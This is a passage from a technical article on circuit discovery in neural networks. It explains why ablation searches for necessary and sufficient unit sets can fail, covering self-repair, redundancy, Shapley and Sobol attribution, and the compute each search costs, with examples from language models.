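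A network can easily violate both conditions. On input A, y is submodular. For example, h2 adds 4 to an empty set but nothing to a set that already has h1. But h4 lowers y, so the first condition fails. With q as the score, the second condition fails, because h2 adds nothing to an empty set but adds 1 to a set that has h1. Forward selection reached 0 with this score, while the best pair reaches 1, so the 63 per cent guarantee does not hold even approximately. Language models contain many units that lower the output score, as Oskin's totals of opposing contributions showed, and a unit with a threshold often needs several inputs at once to become active.

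The guarantee also doesn't carry over to searches that remove the most damaging unit first. If units add less as the set grows, removing them does more damage as the set shrinks, as with h2 once h1 is gone. This redundancy suits forward selection, which needs only one of the two units, but it makes a necessary set harder to find, because the search must remove both units and removing the first causes no loss.

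### When removing more brings the prediction back

Many searches rank the units once and then ask how many they have to remove from the top of the list. One possible ranking uses the absolute path scores on input A, which were 2 for h1 and h2 and 1 for h3 and h4. If h4 comes before h3, the results are:

| Units removed | y | Network predicts the class? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | yes |
| h1 | 4 | yes |
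| h1, h2 | 0 | no |
| h1, h2, h4 | 1 | yes |
| h1, h2, h4, h3 | 0 | no |

Removing two units destroys the prediction, and removing a third restores it, because h4 was lowering the output.

This can make bisection, the usual shortcut for searching a ranked list, return the wrong answer. Bisection tests a number in the middle of the range and discards half the range according to the result. Here the answer lies between 1 and 4, so bisection might test 3 first. Removing three units leaves the prediction intact, so bisection would rule out 1 and 2 as well, on the assumption that removing fewer units also leaves it intact. It would then return 4, although the correct answer is 2.

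Oskin measured how often this happens in language models. For each prediction, he tried every number of removals from a ranked list and compared the smallest number that changed the predicted token with the number bisection found. The percentages below cover only the predictions that changed at some point.

| Model | Predictions tested | Changed at some point | Stayed changed as more went | Bisection exact | Largest excess |
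|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small architecture, trained by Oskin | 39 | 25 | 72% | 84% | 4 |
| The same with a sigmoid nonlinearity | 38 | 37 | 89% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 33 | 31 | 84% | 94% | 16 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 32 | 29 | 83% | 90% | 25 |

For 11 to 28 per cent of predictions, removing more components at some point restored the original token. Bisection was still right most of the time, so the median of its results can look normal even when some individual results are far off.

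The explanation must be less direct than in the small network, because Oskin's lists contain only components that push directly towards the predicted token, so none has the same role as h4. But the components share many of their inputs, and removing one changes what the others compute. Later components may also compensate for part of the removed component's effect, which is called self-repair.

Bisection can overestimate the smallest number of units needed to change the prediction, but it can't underestimate it, because it ends at a number that changes the prediction when one fewer does not. The set it returns is therefore always necessary, though it may contain more units than it needs to. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows how to use the same kind of switch point to find a quasi-minimal sufficient set. The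 whole network reproduces its own output and an empty one does not, so any order of removal includes a unit whose removal breaks the output. Bisection finds such a unit quickly, though not necessarily the first one.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

All these searches can return more units than necessary, and Adolfi and colleagues give reasons to think that no efficient method will always avoid this. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are made of layers of units like the small network here, and asked how the time needed to answer a question about a network grows with its size. The table gives some of their results for a single input, with zero as the replacement value.

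| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient set of at most u units? | NP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most u units whose removal changes the output? | NP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k units that shares a member with every sufficient set? | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k units from a given group? | coNP-complete, but manageable if the group is small |
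| Which units form a sufficient set, and which one of them breaks it when removed? | solvable in polynomial time |

Researchers can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but they know no method that always finds one in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size). NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. For a coNP-complete problem, researchers can quickly check a counterexample, which in this case is a group of k units whose removal changes the output.

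Adolfi and colleagues prove that the first two problems remain hard even when the network has few layers or the requested set is small, unless a widely held conjecture is false. They also show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee a set within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or one whose size is arbitrarily close to the smallest in proportion. The first problem becomes harder still if the set must work on all possible inputs, and counting the sufficient sets for one input is also intractable.

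These are worst-case results, and the proofs may rely on networks unlike any that training produces. A trained network could have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the mixed record of existing methods is evidence against it. Some practical options remain. The single-input versions can be rewritten as logical satisfiability problems, which are also NP-complete but which programs can often solve even in large cases. A researcher who suspects redundancy in a group of ten units can test all 1,024 of its subsets.

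Their analysis helps explain what ACDC does. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal sets. Such a set reproduces the output and has at least one member that must stay for it to do so, though many of the others may be removable. The searches in this section also run in polynomial time, so the same applies to them, except that repeated passes ensure that no member can be removed on its own.

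### A search through a whole language model

In a September 2026 preprint, Oskin searched for both necessary and sufficient sets among the individual components of language models. Most of his results come from a model with the 12-layer architecture of GPT-2 small, which he trained on web text. A component is either one hidden unit or one channel of an attention head. The model has 36,864 units and 9,216 channels, for a total of 46,080 components. He also trained five versions with different kinds of unit and examined twelve released models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. He left out the Pythia models because they compute attention and hidden units in parallel, whereas his formulas assume that the hidden units in each layer receive the output of that layer's attention.

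Oskin trained eight copies of the main model from different random starting points and, before looking at their components, discarded three because they predicted text less well. In the worst of the three, a single component accounted for 90 per cent of the prediction, and removing it changed the answer. A very small set of components can therefore be a sign that the model failed to train properly.

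For necessary sets, he used an upward scan:

1. Rank the components by their direct contribution to the predicted token's logit, and keep the shortest list from the top that makes up 90 per cent of the net sum.
2. At the position where the model is about to predict, zero the first component on the list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on.
3. Stop at the first number that changes the predicted token.

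The median was 13 components. The scan reruns the model at every step but never updates the ranking or puts components back at the end, so its sets can include unnecessary components, such as h3 on input A. The ranking also favours late layers, which write more directly to the output. The later half of the main model gets about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components changes 32 per cent of predictions for the later half and 29 per cent for the earlier half.

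In the bisection test on the main model, removing the whole list left 14 of the 39 predictions unchanged. Oskin leaves such cases out of the median, so the median of 13 covers only the predictions that this method can change. Changing the others would presumably require removing larger sets of units.

Finding a set of components that is sufficient to reproduce a prediction is harder. Keeping the eight components with the largest contributions and zeroing everything else at that position reproduced the token in only 7 per cent of cases. The kept components often produce little because the components that normally drive them are gone. Oskin tried to include those by tracing each component's inputs back through the model, which produced a dependency graph with about 1.6 per cent of all components. In a test on 28 predictions, keeping this graph preserved 54 per cent of them, while keeping the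 same number of top-ranked components preserved 32 per cent. In a test on 150 predictions, the graph preserved 60 per cent and the top-ranked components 65 per cent. The graph's apparent advantage in the smaller test was probably noise, since either percentage could be off by about 19 points with so few predictions.

Keeping more of the graph did not reliably preserve more predictions. When Oskin kept 154, 282, 588 and 1,724 components in Llama-3.2 1B, the model preserved 12, 12, 0 and 38 per cent of predictions, respectively. He attributes this to a fault in the test, arguing that a set that really produced the prediction couldn't do worse when enlarged. The small network is a counterexample to that argument, since h3 alone preserves the prediction on input A and h3 with h4 does not. Zeroing most of a model puts it in an unfamiliar state, but a larger set can also fail because it includes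 components that oppose the prediction.

He therefore used a search that adds only what is missing and then removes what it can:

1. Start with the necessary set from the upward scan, or with the whole ranked list if the scan failed. Zero every other component at that position and run the model.
2. While the model fails to produce the original token, find the member whose contribution to the output has fallen furthest below its normal level. Add the components that normally drive it, strongest first, until it recovers. Treat the prediction itself as a member, driven by the components on the ranked list.
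3. Once the token returns, measure the margin with each member removed by itself. Drop the largest group of the least costly members that the set can lose, and repeat until removing any single member would lose the token.

In the small network, a set containing only p would fail on input B, because p receives its activation from h1. The repair step would add h1, which restores p's activation to 2.

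The search succeeded on 115 of 150 predictions, with a median of 8 components, or 0.017 per cent of the model. On 12 per cent of the 150, the model produced the right token with no components kept at that position. Oskin leaves these out of the median too, since the answer can't be attributed to any set. Where the repair step never succeeded, it had added 489 components on average, so a large set doesn't automatically succeed.

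One of his examples ends with "When everything is going well then you just", and the model predicts "have" next. He found a set of 18 components, seven of them attention channels, that is sufficient for this prediction. Removing just one of these channels, in layer 1, from the intact model changes the prediction. This channel feeds a unit in layer 10, which feeds a unit in the last layer that promotes "have" above every other token. A ranking by direct contribution alone would capture little of the channel's role, because it acts mostly through later units.

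On the twelve released models, the median size of the sufficient sets ranged from 2 to 16. The largest models had small sets, with medians of 4 for Qwen2.5 7B and 2 for Mistral 7B, compared with 13 for OPT 125M. Sufficient sets evidently don't have to grow with the model. But larger models tend to be more confident, and confident predictions depend on fewer components, so the smaller sets may be partly due to confidence rather than model size.

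All these sizes are upper bounds. The last step guarantees that each set is locally minimal, meaning that no single member can be removed, but removing two members together might still leave a sufficient set. On a 24-layer model, a minority of searches used up their allotted runs before finishing and returned only a provisional set.

The search also uses the known answer, checking at every step whether the original token has returned. It can show that a sufficient set exists, but it can't predict which components a new prediction will need. This model has about 5 × 10³² possible sets of eight components, so finding one that produces a given token is weaker evidence about how the model normally works than the set's small size suggests. Random sets of eight never reproduced the token, so it isn't true that almost any set would work, but a search from a different starting point often ends with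 a different set.

The sets depend on their context. When Oskin kept a set at a position in another text, where the intact model predicts a different token, only 7 per cent of the sets still produced their original token. In 89 per cent of cases the result was neither that token nor the intact model's prediction. The components therefore depend on the right information from the earlier tokens, which the model still processes with all 46,080 components.

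## When units back each other up

Every search that works by removing units assumes that the score will fall when an important unit is removed. On input A, removing h1 leaves y at 4, even though h1 alone is enough to produce that value. The search can miss a unit like this because another unit already does the same job, because a later unit compensates for the loss, or because the measure of damage is not very sensitive to the loss of a single unit.

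### Redundancy, self-repair and erasure

When units are redundant, the backup is already active before the ablation. On input A, h2 has an activation of 1 whether or not h1 is ablated, and either unit alone is enough to produce the output.

In self-repair, a later unit changes its activation because of the ablation. Suppose an input signal u is 1, h1 copies it, and a unit in the next layer computes b = ReLU(u − h1). The output is y = 4h1 + 4b. With h1 in place, b is 0 and y is 4. Setting h1 to zero raises b to 1, and y is still 4.

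With erasure, removing a unit also leaves the output unchanged, but no other unit takes over for it. If a later unit computes e = ReLU(h1) and the output is y = 4h1 − 4e, then e cancels whatever h1 adds, so h1 had no effect on the output even before it was removed.

| Arrangement | Other unit before and after h1 goes | y, intact | y without h1 | y without the other unit | y without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
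| Redundancy (h1 and h2) | 1, then 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Self-repair (h1 and b) | 0, then 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Erasure (h1 and e) | 1, then 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Removing h1 alone doesn't change y in any row. Removing the other unit alone reveals erasure, because y then rises. Redundancy and self-repair produce the same output under every removal, so telling them apart also requires recording the other unit's activation.

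The difference affects which searches can find the backup. In the intact network, b is 0, so its gradient and single-ablation scores are both 0. A sequential search finds b by measuring again after removing h1. But b also passes a sufficiency test, because keeping b and removing h1 gives y = 4. The test therefore can't show that the intact network was using h1 and not b.

Real networks mix these cases, and so does the small one. On input A, removing h1 lowers p's contribution by 4. It also lowers q from 1 to 0, and because q opposes p, this offsets the loss of 4. On input B, h2 is inactive, so p's contribution falls by 8, and the same drop in q offsets only half of the loss.

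### Self-repair in language models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a language model with seven billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport a person plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the predicted token's logit while every other layer's output stays the same. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and the later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because later layers that rely on the missing output should work less well too.

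To find out why, they recorded every layer's direct effect, replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, and recorded the direct effects again. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more when an earlier attention layer's output was replaced. Some late blocks of hidden units, which normally lower the predicted token's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Their relative size changed with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 nearly all the response came from blocks lowering the logit less. Much of what looks like a backup taking over is therefore an opposing unit having a weaker effect, as q does on input A.

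An earlier team had suggested that models acquire backups through dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. Their experiments removed whole layers, a much larger disturbance than removing one unit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and ran the models on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

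self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction. Because of this variation, no fixed correction factor could recover the heads' contributions from the measured drops in the logit.

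Some of this repair involves no later unit at all. As explained earlier, a transformer divides the residual stream by its own size before computing the logits, so removing a component usually makes all the remaining contributions count for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head with no later units to respond,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δ(direct effect)

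Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent shift in the divisor offsets more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair. Using the margin as the score reduces the problem, because the margin is usually much smaller than the logit. With the same S/S′, if the margin is 2 and the head contributes 0.5 to it, the margin falls by 0.47.

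Oskin measured the shortfall for individual hidden units and attention channels. He removed the components that contributed most to the predicted token's logit and compared the fall in the logit with the sum of their contributions. The two would have been equal if nothing else had changed. In his main model, the logit fell by only 42 per cent of the sum when he removed 4 components, 50 per cent when he removed 16, and 47 per cent when he removed 64. He attributes the difference to self-repair, but some of it must also come from the rescaling, because he used the raw logit.

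A list of contributions can therefore overstate the effect of removing the units by a factor of about two. The overstatement probably varies between units, so halving every contribution wouldn't correct it.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that part of the response to an ablation also happens when nothing is ablated. The researchers compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the seven model families they studied, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so on average each layer partly reversed what the previous one had added. Layers further apart showed no such pattern.

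To test whether the earlier layer causes the reversal, they scaled its contribution before the next layer received it. The reversal grew stronger when they doubled the contribution and weaker when they shrank it. Removing the contribution entirely could turn the reversal into a boost, most strongly in early layers. They warn that such an extreme change puts the model in a state it never reaches in normal use, and that the boost may have a separate cause.

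When the next layer reverses part of a unit's contribution, and the reversal shrinks with the contribution, ablating the unit has a smaller effect. If a unit adds 1 in some direction and the next layer subtracts 0.6, only 0.4 remains, so removing the unit lowers the total by 0.4. Patrawala and colleagues estimated the next layer's response along the fifty directions in which a layer's output was strongest, which account for at least 15 per cent of its variance. The responses clustered around complete reversal and around reinforcement by half. By this estimate, removing a unit that adds 1 would leave the total unchanged in a completely reversed direction and lower it by 1.5 in a reinforced one. The unit in the reversed direction has no backup, and its contribution doesn't last beyond the next layer, although that layer may still use it.

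This can't fully explain self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues found no such reversal in GPT-2, and Oskin's main model, which has the same architecture, still showed a shortfall of about half.

### All 64 subsets of six neurons

The most direct way to find out how a few units back each other up is to test every combination. In Llama-3.1-8B, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 (2⁶) subsets of their six "an" neurons, which promote words beginning with a vowel.

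They used 100 prompts on which the group had already passed their tests for necessity and sufficiency. For each subset of the six neurons, they kept that subset and the four general-purpose neurons and zeroed all the others in the group's six layers, as in their sufficiency test. They then measured the mean KL divergence from the intact model's prediction. The table identifies the neurons by layer.

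| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six (layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14) | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons has almost no effect. The six separate removals raise the divergence by a combined total of roughly 0.06 at most, while removing all six together raises it by 4.5. A search that scored these neurons by single ablations in this setting would discard the whole group.

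Keeping only the neuron in layer 14 lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, more than keeping any other single neuron does. The other five neurons together can replace it almost perfectly. Keeping just the neurons in layers 5 and 12 holds the divergence at about 0.2, the limit Shilov and colleagues set for a sufficient set. Keeping those in layers 5 and 14 lowers it further, nearly matching all six. Which neurons are kept matters more than how many, because the three in layers 2, 8 and 13 together do much worse than the one in layer 14 alone.

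Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another. The order of the layers supports calling it redundancy. Layer 14 is the last of the six, so removing its neuron can't change the activations of the other five neurons at that position, which were already making whatever contribution they make. Later layers could still respond to the removal, because the experiment didn't hold them fixed.

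Some of the redundancy may also come from using KL divergence, which, like probability, barely changes while the model is nearly certain. If two units each contribute 4 to a margin of 8 in a two-way choice, removing one gives a divergence of only 0.02 and removing both gives 0.69, although neither unit compensates for the other. Measuring the margin for the same 64 subsets would show how much of the pattern comes from using KL divergence.

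Other groups have far less redundancy. In a group of seven neurons that helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as a file name, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron is in layer 23, the earliest of the group's four layers. The rest of the group may depend on it, or it may carry something that no other member does. Ablating neurons one at a time would find it. The same test can therefore work well for one behaviour and fail for another in the same model, and a researcher could not tell from the single-ablation scores of the "an" neurons that it had failed.

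### Averaging over every order of removal

Testing every subset produces a long table, so researchers often reduce it to one number per unit. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a group's total result among its members. Put the units in a random order, add them one at a time, and record how much each one changes the score when it joins. A unit's Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

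φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ y(S ∪ {i}) − y(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain unit i, n is the number of units, and |S| is the number of units in S. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i.

On input A, h1 adds 4 to y if it comes before h2 and nothing if it comes after. Each case occurs in half the orders, so h1's value is the average, 2, and h2's value is 2 for the same reason. In every order, h3 adds 1 and h4 subtracts 1. The values (2, 2, 1, −1) sum to 4, the difference between y with all the units kept and y with all of them removed.

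Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, justify the formula as the only one that meets four conditions. The values sum to the total. A unit that never changes the score gets zero. Two units that are interchangeable in every set get equal values. If the score is the sum of two scores, each unit's value is the sum of its values under those two scores.

The path scores on input A were also (2, 2, 1, −1), but the two methods can disagree because path scores divide credit by the size of the activations, while Shapley values divide it by how much each unit changes the output when others are missing. If h1 is 3 and h2 is 1, either unit is still enough for the full 4, so the Shapley values are again 2 and 2. Along a straight path from zero, the sum of the two activations reaches 1 a quarter of the way along. At that point h1 has contributed three times as much to the sum as h2, so the path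 scores are 3 and 1.

Exact Shapley values require the score of every subset, which is impossible for a whole network. Ghorbani and Zou estimated them for the 17,216 channels of Inception-v3, an image classifier, using its accuracy on a batch of images as the score. They replaced removed channels with their mean outputs and didn't retrain the network. The sampling worked as follows:

1. Put the channels in a random order and remove them one after another, recording how much accuracy each removal costs.
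2. Once accuracy falls below a set level, stop measuring and count the remaining channels in that order as contributing nothing.
3. Repeat with new orders, keeping a running average and a confidence interval for each channel.
4. Take further samples only for channels that might or might not belong in the top 100. Stop when there are none left.

Stopping early cut computation nearly tenfold. On a smaller network, concentrating on the undecided channels cut it by about another factor of ten.

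Removing the 10 channels with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random channels made no difference. The ranking therefore finds channels that the network's accuracy depends on, but comparing them with random channels doesn't show whether averaging over combinations found any that single ablations would have missed.

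It may not find many redundant channels. The saving from stopping early suggests that the network fails once about a tenth of its channels have been removed at random. If so, a channel with no backup gets credit whenever it falls within that first tenth, which happens in 10 per cent of orders. If two channels back each other up, the loss appears only when both fall within the first tenth, which happens in about 1 per cent of orders, and they share the credit. Each would then score about a twentieth as much as an equally important channel without a backup. Shapley values handle redundancy well in a network of four units, but much less well in one that fails long before both channels in most pairs have been removed.

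### Sobol indices

Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each unit. To apply them to ablation, let every unit be on or off at random, independently and with probability one half, and let y vary as a result. Two indices describe unit i:

first-order index = Var(E[y | state of i]) / Var(y)

total-effect index = E[Var(y | states of all other units)] / Var(y)

Var is the variance and E is the average. The first-order index measures the unit's effect by itself, averaged over the states of the other units. The total-effect index also includes all of the unit's interactions with them.

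On input A, h1 and h2 together contribute 4 if at least one is on, which has a probability of ¾. The variance of this part is 16 × ¾ × ¼ = 3. Since h3 and h4 add ¼ each, the total variance is 3.5. The average of y is 2 higher with h1 on than with it off, which gives a variance of 1 and a first-order index of 1/3.5 = 0.29. The total effect is based on the variance from switching h1 on and off while the other units stay fixed. This variance is 4 if h2 is off and 0 if h2 is on, so it averages 2, and the total-effect index is 2/3.5 = 0.57.

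| Unit | Single ablation | Shapley value | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| h2 | 0 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| h3 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| h4 | −1 | −1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The gap between a unit's two indices shows how much of its effect depends on other units. The gap is half the total effect for h1 and h2, and zero for h3 and h4. The total-effect indices add up to more than 1 because those for h1 and h2 both include the variance the two units produce jointly. The indices also omit the sign of each effect, so they don't distinguish h3, which raises the output, from h4, which lowers it.

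The indices depend on the probability that each unit is on. If that probability is 0.9, h1's first-order index falls to 0.04 and its total-effect index to 0.43, while both indices for h3 rise to 0.27. h3 now ranks above h1 on the first-order index, because h2 is nearly always on and compensates when h1 is off. A probability of one half is also hard to justify in a large network, since almost every sample would have close to half the units off. If the network fails in that state, the indices describe how the output of a failed network varies.

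Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, connect the two approaches by using Shapley values to divide variance. This splits the joint variance between the units involved, so h1 and h2 would each get 0.43, and the four shares would sum to 1. They applied the calculation to changes in the input image to find which ones make a unit's activation vary, so their results identify what units respond to, not which units drive the output.

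In *MS-BACO*, Sadeghyan and Asadi (2018) computed the total-effect index of hidden units to trim networks with one hidden layer. They warn that using sensitivity alone may leave redundant units in the network. In the small network, for example, a rule that keeps every unit with a high index would keep both h1 and h2. They therefore also measure the correlation between the units' activations and favour sets whose units differ from each other.

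Correlation over a dataset can miss units that back each other up on a particular input. Suppose h1 takes the values 1, 2 and 0 on inputs A, B and C, while h2 takes the values 1, 0 and 0. Their correlation is zero, yet on input A either one can replace the other.

### What an average leaves out

A high Shapley value or total-effect index shows that a unit matters in some combinations, but not which ones. For example, on input A, the output score p − q is 1 if either h1 or h2 is on, whereas the output score q is 1 only if both are on.

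| | Score p − q | Score q |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of h1 and h2 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| First-order indices | ⅓ and ⅓ | ⅓ and ⅓ |
| Total-effect indices | ⅔ and ⅔ | ⅔ and ⅔ |
| Smallest sufficient sets | h1, or h2 | h1 with h2 |
| Smallest necessary sets | h1 with h2 | h1, or h2 |

Every average is the same, although either unit alone is enough for one score and the other score requires both. A researcher with only these averages can't tell whether removing h1 would leave the score unchanged or bring it to zero. Measuring the score with h1 removed, and again with both units removed, shows which is true.

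An average can still supply candidates for a sequential search, because it gives h1 and h2 high scores, while single ablation gives them zero.

Such a search returns one set, but a redundant network has others. Oskin ran his search for sufficient sets twice on each prediction, once from the necessary set and once from random components, to test how much the result depends on the starting point. The search succeeded on 89 per cent of predictions when it started from the necessary set and 85 per cent when it started from random components, and the median set size was the same. Where both searches succeeded, the two sets typically shared 31 per cent of the components that appeared in either, compared with 0.04 per cent for random sets of the same sizes, so the searches often found some of the same components. But a fifth of the pairs had no component in common, and for those predictions neither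 set can be called the one that produces the token.

### The sentiment neuron

The well-known claim about a "sentiment neuron" is an example of how redundancy complicates interpretation. Radford and colleagues trained a language model on about 86 million Amazon reviews and found one neuron whose activation strongly predicts whether a review is positive or negative.

Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much sentiment prediction depends on the sentiment neuron. They ran the language model on each review and trained a simple classifier to predict the sentiment from the neurons' final activations. They did this with all the neurons, without the sentiment neuron, and with the sentiment neuron alone. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on four collections of reviews.

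| Neurons available | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8 | 87.5 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9 | 87.0 | 90.7 | 91.8 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.5 | 84.5 | 88.3 | 91.5 |

The sentiment neuron alone comes within about three percentage points of the full set's accuracy. Leaving it out lowers accuracy by less than one point, except on the first collection, where accuracy rises slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford reviews, each using 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most of them did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Information about sentiment is therefore spread widely through the model, and the sentiment neuron holds an unusually concentrated copy of it.

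However, they trained a new classifier for each row of the table. With the neuron removed, the new classifier could put more weight on the others, much as retraining after each cut allowed in Mozer and Smolensky's method. The results show that the remaining neurons contain enough information to replace the sentiment neuron, but not that the original classifier could do without it. The original classifier gives that neuron an unusually large weight, so setting the neuron to zero while keeping all the weights fixed could do much more damage.

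## What a search costs and how to shorten it

Shilov and colleagues could test every subset of their six "an" neurons because there are only 64 subsets. Each additional neuron doubles that number, so a search through a whole model has to leave most combinations untested. We can estimate how much each kind of search can cover by counting how often the network has to run.

### Counting the runs

For one input and n units, one forward pass and one backward pass give every unit's gradient score, regardless of n. Integrated gradients repeats this pair of passes at every step along the path, and Mueller and colleagues used five steps. Removing each unit individually takes n forward passes. Full backward elimination tries n removals in the first step, n − 1 in the second and so on down to 1, for a total of n(n + 1)/2. Testing every subset takes 2ⁿ forward passes.

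*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers with 14,336 hidden units each for the eight-billion-parameter model, or 458,752 in total. The last column of the table is based on an assumed speed of 100 runs per second.

| Search | Runs for n units | Small network (n = 4) | Llama-3.1-8B | Time for Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | under a second |
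| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 5 forward, 5 backward | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | under a second |
| Single ablations | n | 4 | 458,752 | 76 minutes |
| Full backward elimination | n(n + 1)/2 | 10 | 1.05 × 10¹¹ | 33 years |
| Every subset | 2ⁿ | 16 | a number with over 138,000 digits | – |

Backward elimination takes so many runs because it reaches small sets last. A search that removes the most damaging unit first can stop as soon as the prediction changes, so it finds k units in about kn runs. For 13 units, the median in Oskin's main model, this search would take about 6 million runs in Llama, or 17 hours.

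*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a beam search, which keeps several promising sets at each step instead of only the best one. This makes an early mistake less harmful, but keeping b sets takes about b times as many runs. The paper limited the search to 50 neurons. On 15 of 16 prompts, the search found a set within that limit with a faithfulness of at least 0.95, and the median size was 12 neurons. On the remaining prompt, the search reached the limit without finding such a set.

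Some versions of integrated gradients also need much more compute than the table suggests. Mueller and colleagues describe one that follows a separate path for each layer, which takes 160 pairs of passes for 32 layers. Following a separate path for each component takes even longer. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) puts the compute for doing this with attention heads at about 25 GPU-days per task in models with at least eight billion parameters. With ten steps and Llama's 1,024 heads, a separate path for each head requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt, whereas ablating every head takes 1,024 forward passes. Integrated gradients therefore uses less compute than ablation only when many units share a path.

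All these counts are for one input. On 100 inputs, ablating Llama's units one at a time takes 46 million runs, or more than five days at the same speed. Treating a unit at each token as a separate candidate multiplies the count by the number of tokens. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion candidates in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

The number of runs is a fair measure of the computation a search needs, because a single run of an artificial network takes little compute. However, in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, Sharma and Srivastava (2020) prove that even simulating certain models of biological circuits is intractable in the worst case under standard assumptions.

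### Batching and reusing work

Batching shortens a search without changing its results. A graphics processor can run many copies of an input at once, with a different unit set to zero for each copy. The number of runs stays the same, but larger batches reduce the total time until the processor reaches its capacity.

Reusing earlier results also shortens the search without reducing accuracy. Removing a unit in layer 20 doesn't change the activations in layers 1 to 19, so the run can start from stored copies of them. Averaged over all layers, this saves about half the computation. In a language model like Llama, each token receives information only from earlier tokens. If the researcher removes units only at the last token, the results for all the other tokens stay valid, and each run has to process just one token. All 458,752 single ablations on a 1,024-token prompt then take roughly as much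 computation as processing 450 such prompts.

Single ablations are practical for one prompt and one position, even in a large model, but become impractical over many prompts or positions. Batching helps less with a sequential search, because the search can test all the candidates for one step together but has to finish that step before starting the next.

### Blocks and halving

Ablating units in blocks reduces the number of runs. The researcher removes b units together and tests the units in a block one by one only if removing the block changes the score. If m blocks change the score, the search takes n/b + mb runs. This total is smallest when b = √(n/m), where it equals 2√(nm). For Llama with m = 10, the best block size is 214, and the search takes about 4,300 runs instead of 458,752.

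But effects within a block can cancel. On input A, removing either h3 or h4 alone changes y by 1, but removing both leaves y at 4, so the search would discard them. Removing h1 and h2 as one block, however, reveals the joint effect that single ablations miss. The researcher then has to restore h1 and h2 one at a time to find out which matter.

This works only because h1 and h2 are in the same block. If the blocks are h1 with h3 and h2 with h4, removing each block in turn gives a y of 3 and 5, and neither result shows that h1 and h2 matter as a pair. With random blocks of 214 units in Llama, two given units have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of sharing a block. Blocks therefore help little with redundancy unless the researcher has a reason to group the backups together.

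Once the units are ranked, bisecting the list takes only about 19 runs for 458,752 units, although it can return too large a set.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* looks for the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that are at least 50 per cent necessary and 50 per cent sufficient for subject-verb agreement. Finding the exact number would take too many runs, so the paper tests only powers of two and interpolates between them. Pythia-1B has 131,072 neurons to rank, which leaves only 18 sizes to test. A reported set of 42 neurons is an estimate between the tested sizes of 32 and 64.

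### Sampling random sets

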